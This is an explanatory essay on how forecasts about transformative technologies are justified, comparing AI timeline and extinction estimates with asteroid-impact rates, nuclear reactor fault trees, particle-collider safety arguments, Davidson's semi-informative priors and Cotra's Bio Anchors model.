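# Rigour and intuition in judgements about transformative technologies

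## What is a key judgement about a technology, and what could justify it?

A transformative technology is one whose effects would match or exceed those of the industrial revolution. Governments, companies and researchers have to decide what to do about such technologies before anyone has seen their effects. These decisions often depend on one or two estimates, called key judgements, such as when a capability will arrive or how likely it is to end in catastrophe. The practice is older than artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1970s, nuclear experts had to estimate the likelihood of a disastrous accident at a power plant. Risk science grew out of that work and similar questions about smoking, food safety and global warming. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets out its principles. Most of the recent argument has been about AI, and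 concerns whether people can derive these estimates from data, laws or formal models, or whether the estimates ultimately rest on someone's overall sense of the evidence.

### A date and a probability

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, released *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Because of this forecast, the paper recommends drastic action, ideally a pause across the whole industry followed by an international agreement.

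Different arrival dates for advanced AI would support different policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, considers when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at a human level. It pairs arrival by the early 2030s with urgent spending on safety, and arrival in the 2050s or later with narrower regulation and a warning about the downsides of preparing too much. Well-informed people disagree about when such AI will arrive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real use inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks than the influential forecasts project.

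The probability of a catastrophe also matters because it affects whether drastic action is justified. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and proven skill in prediction, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report medians of 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. With roughly eight billion people now alive, the expected toll is 240 million deaths on the first estimate and 30 million on the second. Either toll would justify enormous expense, perhaps even a halt to AI development, so a government would reach much the same conclusion whichever estimate it accepted. At one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000, fewer than die on American roads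 in a single year, and drastic action would be hard to justify on these grounds. The case for such action therefore depends heavily on whether anyone has good reason to prefer 1% to one in a million.

### Three ways to support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor identify three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic, and argue that none of them produces a usable probability of extinction from AI.

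One way to justify a judgement is to count past cases. A car insurer estimates a new customer's chance of an accident from the accident records of similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and narrows the group by age or type of car where it has the data. The group of past cases that the estimator treats as similar enough is called the reference class. Someone still has to choose it, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the choice of data, which an insurance company can tolerate.

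Another way to justify a judgement is to calculate from a model or law that everyone trusts. Two fair dice can land in 36 equally likely ways and only one of them is a double six, so we know without throwing the dice that the chance of a double six is 1/36.

That leaves a person's overall judgement. A doctor who examines a patient with chest pain may put the chance of a heart attack at 30%, drawing on published frequencies, some physiology and how ill the patient looks, without being able to write down the rule that combined them. Analysts do the same. Between August and October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers looked at performance data, training compute (the computing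 power used to build a model), staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They then estimated that AI itself accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current speed-up, a figure that Lifland and colleagues quote and describe as a guess.

The insurer's estimate and the dice calculation are formal derivations, in which stated rules lead from data or accepted laws to a result. Anyone who accepts the inputs must accept the result. But a person has to judge that the dice are fair and that last year's drivers resemble this year's, so even a derivation depends partly on judgement. The insurer is in a comfortable position because few people dispute its inputs and it can correct them every year using new claims.

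### What the probability is a probability of

People who disagree about these numbers sometimes mean different things by "probability". On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way, such as the half of all fair coin tosses that land heads. On the subjective reading, it is a measure of how confident a person is in a claim, given what that person knows. Suppose a coin has already landed under someone's hand. A friend who has peeked will give a different probability of heads from one who has not, and on the subjective reading neither is making a mistake.

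Extinction by 2100 can happen at most once, so the frequency reading gives no probability for it unless somebody can place it in a series of similar events. Forecasts of it are therefore almost always subjective. Wilson and colleagues recommend comparing such a probability with a familiar chance. Someone who gives 25% is as confident as they would be that two coin tosses will both land heads. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish randomness, which study cannot remove, from lack of knowledge, which it can reduce. Frequencies describe randomness well, but the dates and catastrophes at issue here mostly involve lack of knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that assigning a probability to a unique event is legitimate in principle. They object that the probabilities given for human extinction from AI lack justification and that governments may act on them anyway.

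The usual account of how a subjective probability should change with evidence is Bayesian. The person starts with a prior, the probability before seeing the evidence, and multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 9% of people without it, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten. A doctor whose prior was 1% (odds of 1 to 99) should move to odds of 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A doctor whose prior was 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should move to odds of 10 to 9, or about 53%. Two doctors can therefore accept the same test, calculate correctly and still disagree widely. In medicine, hospital records can often settle which prior was right. A technology without precedent has no such records, and weak evidence leaves people close to their priors.

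### Inputs that somebody has to choose

Formal models of technological progress raise a similar difficulty through their parameters, the numbers a model needs as inputs. The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. To get a date from the trend, the modellers had to decide how long a horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows the right value and that possibly no finite value is right. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his median for this parameter (at 80% success) from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

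Modellers use sensitivity analysis to test how much a change like that matters, altering the inputs or the form of the model and seeing how far the result moves. Going from a horizon of one year to three requires about 1.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, which was Kokotajlo's median estimate, that takes a little over six months on a plain exponential trend. In this simplified calculation, his being impressed by one model moved the forecast date by about half a year.

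In a second example, METR's study of Anthropic used the company's own index of benchmark scores to estimate that capabilities had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Both 1.1 and 1.4 are below the interval, because it allows for noise within one method of analysis but not for error from the choice of method. METR's researchers said they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. A view like this, which adjusts a model's output for what the model leaves out, is an all-things-considered estimate, and the adjustment is itself a judgement.

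### Checking forecasts against events

Subjective probabilities can be tested. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, since a single 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Calibration is not enough by itself. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

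Forecasters therefore use scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is her average over many questions.

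Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who is 70% confident and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and if she hedges and says 50%, she gets 0.25 whatever happens. The score can't be calculated until the outcomes are known, however, and Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of human-level AI have no resolved cases on which to check calibration.

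### Rigour, precision and openness

Arguments about these estimates often confuse three separate properties. An estimate has a rigorous basis to the extent that a formal derivation supports it. It is precise to the extent that it commits its author to something definite, so "8%" is more precise than "5 to 15%", which is more precise than "a real possibility". Its basis is open if the author tells readers what the estimate rests on, including any guesswork.

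The most common mistake is to confuse precision with rigour. Insurers and engineers usually derive their numbers, so readers come to assume that a number has been derived; Narayanan and Kapoor call this a strong cognitive bias. False precision is the related fault of stating a result more exactly than its basis allows. For example, it would have been false precision for METR to put AI's share of the speed-up at 81.3% instead of "perhaps ≈80%".

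The opposite mistake is to assume that an estimate without a rigorous basis must be careless or dishonest. The doctor who says "about 30%, and that is my overall impression" gives a definite number and is candid about where it came from. This is an explicit intuition, meaning a judgement that is stated precisely, often as a number, and openly labelled as resting on its author's overall sense of the evidence. Wilson and colleagues similarly distinguish the strength of the knowledge behind a risk assessment from the quality of the assessment. A team with sound methods and little data has weak knowledge, but its assessment may be considerably better than that of a team that has good data and conceals its assumptions.

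Openness also comes in degrees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know what kind of judgement the 80% is, but they cannot use most of that evidence to form their own.

A judgement can also be candid without being precise. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's body for research on AI risks, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he read the institute's conclusion to a parliamentary committee: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The quoted conclusion contains no probability, and "could" is compatible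 with both 5% and 60%. Burnham nevertheless announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and a plan for a G20 agreement, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records.

### What to do when the derivation is missing

When a decision is pressing and nobody can derive the key judgement, one answer is to leave that judgement out. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view of extinction probabilities in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's hunch cannot provide one. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or in private decisions, and they see a use for forecasting nearer milestones.

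A second answer is to state the intuition as a number and make clear that it is an intuition. Declining to give a probability does not postpone the decision. A government that leaves AI development alone is acting as though the risk were small or the remedies worse, and a written number at least lets other people see and challenge that assumption. But readers may not understand the number as its author meant it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited her 15% probability of AI doom as evidence of her optimism.

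The judgement can also be stated in words, as a range of probabilities or through scenarios, instead of as a single number. Sarma and colleagues favour scenarios, and compare them with defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible, grave attack without first agreeing on its probability.

METR's 80% shows how much these answers differ in practice. Someone who insisted on derivation would have published the measured growth in benchmark scores and left out AI's share of it. An advocate of explicit intuitions would have published the 80%, called it a guess and described the evidence as fully as Anthropic allowed. Someone wary of single numbers might have written only that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues would then have had less to calculate with. They combined the 80% with METR's estimate of the overall speed-up to get an AI-driven acceleration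 of 1.7 times, and METR's report was the largest single reason they gave for moving their forecast to 2027.

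## Can the probability be derived from past cases or known laws?

### Asteroids

Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe will hit the Earth, although nobody has ever seen it happen. They start from small impacts. US government sensors detect objects a few metres across exploding in the atmosphere several times a year. Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, explains why the number of asteroids falls in a regular way as size increases. When a big asteroid breaks up in a collision, its many fragments have a higher total chance of colliding again and breaking into still smaller pieces. Over billions of years this has produced a power law, in which each doubling in size reduces the number of asteroids by the same factor.

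A power law lets researchers estimate how often large impacts happen from how often small ones do. Douglas ReVelle, Peter Brown and colleagues did this in 2002 with about 300 fireballs that satellites had recorded since 1994, as Science News' *Bursting in Air* reports. They estimated that an explosion with the energy of 5 kilotons of TNT happens about once a year. In their data, the frequency of explosions above a given energy was inversely proportional to that energy raised to the power 0.9. The Tunguska explosion, which flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908, released an estimated 10 megatons, or 2,000 times the energy of a 5-kiloton explosion. Since 2,000 to the power 0.9 is about 935, a blast of that size should happen roughly once in 935 years, close to the team's own figure of once in a thousand. An exponent of 0.8 would shorten the interval to about 440 years.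 *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) reports a statistical test that supports a power law for fireballs over about a thousandfold range of energies but leaves its exponent very uncertain.

Astronomers can find larger asteroids with telescopes, so they don't have to rely on extrapolation alone. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the orbits of five million asteroids over 150 years, and three of them hit the Earth. That is a chance of four in a billion per asteroid per year. Multiplying it by an estimated 22,800 real asteroids at least 140 metres across gives about 9 impacts per 100,000 years. Three hits is a small sample, and one more or one fewer would have changed the answer to 12 or 6. But Ernst Öpik's estimate in 1958, when astronomers had discovered far fewer asteroids, was 4.6 per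 100,000 years. Other published estimates range from 1 to 50, and they haven't steadily risen or fallen as astronomers discovered more asteroids. Nugent and colleagues infer that the undiscovered asteroids probably follow much the same kinds of orbit as the discovered ones.

The fireball and telescope methods disagree about impact rates for asteroids around 10 metres across, the size at which they overlap and should match. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroid population, gives about a quarter of the impact rate estimated from fireballs. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, compared four sets of observations with modelled rates and found that the observed rates were between 2.2 and 21 times higher. The cause is still unknown. One possible explanation is that a planet's gravity recently tore some larger asteroids apart, but the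 orbits examined in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) show no evidence of this.

Deriving a risk of catastrophe from an impact rate also requires estimating the effects of impacts, for which there is less evidence. In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison put the threshold for a global catastrophe between 0.5 and 3 kilometres, and assumed that an asteroid above it would kill a quarter of the world's population. Boslough reports that newer simulations suggest smaller asteroids might be enough. Researchers have little data on global effects, as Nugent and colleagues note, so they have to work from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts.

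So even the model case of derivation contains some large uncertainties, though it still deserves more trust than a curve fitted to data and extended. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows this with terrorism. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls follow a power law. Extending that trend to the death of all humans gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take the number seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight downward curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The power law's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period the data cover.

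The asteroid calculation has a similar form, but astronomers know of a physical process that explains why the line should continue, and they can check its upper end by counting asteroids. The process also changes too slowly to matter over a century. Terrorism has no such process, and terrorists change their methods.

### Adding up the parts of a reactor

In the early 1970s, American commercial reactors had not been running long enough to show how often serious accidents happened, and earlier estimates of their probability were wildly inconsistent. The engineer Norman Rasmussen proposed to calculate it from the ways a plant's components could fail, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Although the plants were new, engineers had long experience with components such as pumps, valves and switches. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy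 Commission, agreed to the plan with misgivings, wondering, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

Rasmussen's team used fault trees. The analyst starts with an accident, such as a loss of cooling, and works backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it. Where several components must all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate so long as they are small. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if its main pump and its backup both fail, and each fails once in every thousand times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But if both pumps run on the same power supply, which fails once in every 10,000 times, the chance is at least one in 10,000. An analyst who overlooked the shared power supply would get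 an answer at least a hundred times too low, even with correct arithmetic.

The result was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. It was the first full-scale use of the method, which engineers call probabilistic risk assessment. The team concluded that small coolant leaks and operator mistakes contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown. The executive summary was reassuring about the overall risk, and critics attacked the study for unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data and flawed calculations.

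The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed, according to the NRC's summary, that the study had in general greatly understated the error bounds. When Robert MacNeil asked Lewis on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were, Lewis replied, "That's exactly right."

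Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply to the review, defended the study as cautious, arguing that its average estimate of the risk was most likely 12 times too high. But the same analysis also found that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Defenders and critics could therefore agree that Rasmussen's team had been too confident, even if they disagreed about whether its estimate was too high or too low.

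The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and cautioned its staff about using the method. Two months later, in 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and errors by its operators. According to the NRC's history, the accident restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified both causes in advance. The team had evidently been better at identifying how a reactor might fail than at estimating how often it would. The NRC says it now uses such calculations together with engineers' qualitative judgement.

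### Sixty-four years without success

A fault tree needs a design to work from, and nobody had one for human-level AI when Davidson estimated when it might arrive, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. He wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who received one update a year on how much effort was going into the field and whether it had produced AGI. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036.

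The simplest version of the model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last *N* days should put that chance at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). By the same rule, after 64 years without AGI, the chance of another year without it is 65/66. The chance of 16 more such years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, leaving about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

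The trouble is what the rule implies about 1956. Before any research had taken place, it gave a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely go that well, so Davidson replaced the 50% with a number that the user chooses, the first-trial probability, *f*. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is

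1/(*n* + 1/*f*)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *f* is 1/2. Multiplying out the years as before gives 16/(79 + 1/*f*) as the chance of success in the 16 years after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability, *f* | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance over the next 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

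Every row uses the same data, so the prior alone explains why the answer varies sixfold across the lower three rows, which cover the range Davidson thought reasonable. The evidence is too weak to bring the estimates close together. Someone who started at 1/1000 already expected a long wait, so 64 years of failure lower that person's annual estimate by only about 6%. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% could not justify it by the failures so far, and must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

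Davidson tried to narrow down *f* with reference classes, which raised the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes of past cases, these give different frequencies, and the data do not determine which class to use. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, but the list left out failures, and he thought the class could support values from 1/3000 to 1/50. The class of technologies that transformed work and society suggested a value below 1/130, assuming there had been two. The best data were on notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 each year, but Davidson considered this class the least informative because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He combined the classes without a formula, settled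 on about 1/300, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

He also had to decide what counts as a trial. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in research effort. It rises to 15% if each trial is an increase in the computing power used to train AI systems. He weighted these versions by intuition and arrived at 8% overall, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He acknowledged that many of his inputs were highly subjective.

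Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model's assumptions to a wider audience. One reader of the LessWrong forum version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability, and called the prior "useless". Davidson had already argued that the trials need not be literally real, because the model is just a way of spreading probability over how much time or effort AGI will take, and other models with similar inputs give similar answers. If he is right, the result depends even more heavily on the inputs. The model also leaves out how capable AI systems have become, so it describes what someone might reasonably believe before looking at that evidence. Davidson acknowledged that this evidence was the most important for some people, and forecasters in 2026 have a great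 deal of it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Particle physicists have produced probabilities of catastrophe so low that they seem to settle the matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why they may not. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance provided that the report's argument is sound. To get the overall probability, a reader has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

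P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, P(X | A) is its probability if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

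Ord and colleagues' main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people worried that its collisions might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up in stars and destroyed them, so the rate at which astronomers see stars explode limits how often this could happen. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

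The calculation took around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk of disaster. An error wouldn't necessarily mean a disaster. But for the possibility of error to add less than 2 in a billion to the total risk, the probability of disaster given an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million. It may well be that low, but the cosmic-ray calculation can't show this, because the probability applies only if that calculation is wrong.

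In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit. The case supports Ord and colleagues' view that expert safety arguments can contain serious mistakes, but it is little evidence of how often such mistakes conceal a disaster.

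Errors of this kind can be harmful even when the science is good. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model omitted the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing crew, one of whom died.

Ord and colleagues took their rough figure for the chance of a flaw from a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Using biomedical papers is another choice of reference class, and they accept that physics may be less prone to error. They also admit that nobody has much idea of the probability of disaster given a flaw. Their correction therefore requires two intuitive judgements to adjust a derived number. They reply that even a reader who is 90% sure their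 approach is mistaken should raise their estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider shows how physicists can reduce the problem. The worry was that the collider would create microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any such black hole would evaporate, and that one which did not would probably be unable to shed its electric charge. If both claims failed, they argued, the long lives of certain dense stars would still rule out a black hole that could swallow the Earth quickly. All three arguments would have to fail before anyone was in danger. Their paper gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of any argument in physics, so the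 figure cannot be the overall probability of disaster, however good the reasoning behind it.

This correction matters only when the calculated probability is tiny. If a sound argument gave 10%, allowing for a small chance of error might raise it to 10.001% or lower it. The formula is therefore a reason to distrust claims of near-certain safety. It does not support any particular estimate for AI, where published figures are often several per cent and are not based on any accepted calculation.

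### How different is AI?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, and no theory, so nobody can calculate it from known laws. They say that none of the proposed classes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, provides any information about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. They accept that theory can give the probability of an asteroid impact, because that system is purely physical, unlike technological progress and governance. In their view, attempts to model AI progress by comparing computers with the human brain rest on far weaker assumptions than the asteroid calculation and do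 not address loss of control at all.

But they concede that uniqueness is "a matter of degree, not kind", and that analysts always choose a reference class by intuition. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility of Greece leaving the euro in 2015. No country had left before, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

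After this concession, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that AI catastrophe is too far along the scale, not just that it is unlike anything before it. They accept a variation of 20% for car insurance, but many respectable estimates vary by far more. Asteroid researchers disagree by a factor of 2 to 21 about objects the size of a house, and a defender of the reactor study thought its average was out by a factor of 12. Davidson's answer varied by a factor of six within the range of priors he favoured. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th-percentile AI expert gave extinction from AI at least 100 times the probability that the 25th-percentile superforecaster did.

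That last spread is much wider, but as the concession implies, the difference is one of degree. The spread also combines disagreement between people with disagreement between methods, so the comparison is only rough. A better reason to separate AI from asteroids is that astronomers can work on their disagreement by recording more fireballs and finding more asteroids, just as the reactor engineers could collect more data on failing pumps. No comparable set of observations would show how often people lose control of superintelligent AI. titotal considers counting the deaths that AI has caused so far and extending the trend, as with terrorism. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and any result would describe today's systems, while the worry is about future ones.

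Past research programmes provide some evidence of how long difficult technologies take to develop, even if Davidson could not get a precise answer from them. There is much less evidence for claims about losing control of a superintelligent system, so a forecast that depends on both timing and loss of control is weakest on loss of control.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the opposite case from a similar premise. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against launching. The paper argues that the difference in objectivity between the engineers' probabilities and those of people who worry about AI is "one of degree", since the engineers had no large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to extract imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments. This argument is a good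 reply to anyone who would ignore every risk whose probability has not been derived. But it does not supply a derivation for AI, and the engineers at least had a particular machine to examine.

Human behaviour creates a further difficulty. titotal notes that astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid heading for the Earth, but have no reliable data on whether people would manage to deflect it. They can still calculate the risk if nobody tries, which gives governments a clear baseline. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI and no risk, and companies already work to make their systems controllable because customers want that. Estimating the danger therefore requires forecasting what developers and governments will do, including how they will respond to the estimate.

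## What did the Bio Anchors model derive, and what did it assume?

Davidson's semi-informative priors left out what AI systems could already do and how people build them. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, had used this kind of evidence in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors to estimate when somebody would first train "transformative AI", software with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Her model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

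The blogger Scott Alexander explains the model in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain and its evolution as guides. She then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for that much computation.

### How much computation would it take?

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

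Cotra began with an estimate by another colleague, Joe Carlsmith, that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by about one spike a second and one FLOP per spike gives a figure in the middle of this range. The first two numbers rest on measurements, but the third is a judgement about how much computation a synapse does. Cotra then judged that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain and would need 10¹⁶ FLOPs a second. She based this partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, but the results of those comparisons varied by five orders of magnitude (powers of ten).

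Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Cotra estimated that a system of this size would contain about 10¹⁵ adjustable numbers, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. She extrapolated from scaling laws, which describe how training computation has grown with the size of past systems, and estimated that training would take between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOPs. The range is wide because of what she called the horizon, the time a system has to wait to find out how well it has done. Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone starting a company may wait ten years. (METR uses "time horizon" for a different measure, which concerns the length of tasks.) Nobody knew what horizon a transformative system would need, so Cotra used a short, a medium and a long one, with each step up requiring a thousand times as much computation.

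This chain of reasoning contains many assumptions, so Cotra also made three estimates in other ways. The first was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second for about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOPs. But evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so she also estimated the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. If 10²⁰ animals are alive at any time and each performs 10⁵ FLOPs a second, they perform 10⁴¹ FLOPs over 10¹⁶ seconds. This treats every animal as a nematode worm, because the others add little to the total. Finally, she treated the information in the human genome as the adjustable numbers of an AI with a long horizon, which gave about 10³³ FLOPs.

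These six estimates are the "anchors". Cotra turned each into a probability distribution and weighted it by how plausible she found it. She also judged how quickly better algorithms would reduce each requirement, and by how much in total.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOPs) | Time for better algorithms to halve it | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | about 100-fold |
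| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | about 100-fold |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | about 10,000-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | about 100,000-fold |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020. Some of her medians are well above what the simple calculations give, most obviously for the human lifetime, where the median is 10,000 times higher. Alexander points out that 10²⁴ FLOPs is only slightly more than GPT-3 needed, so if that were enough, somebody would soon have built human-level AI by accident.

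### When could somebody afford it?

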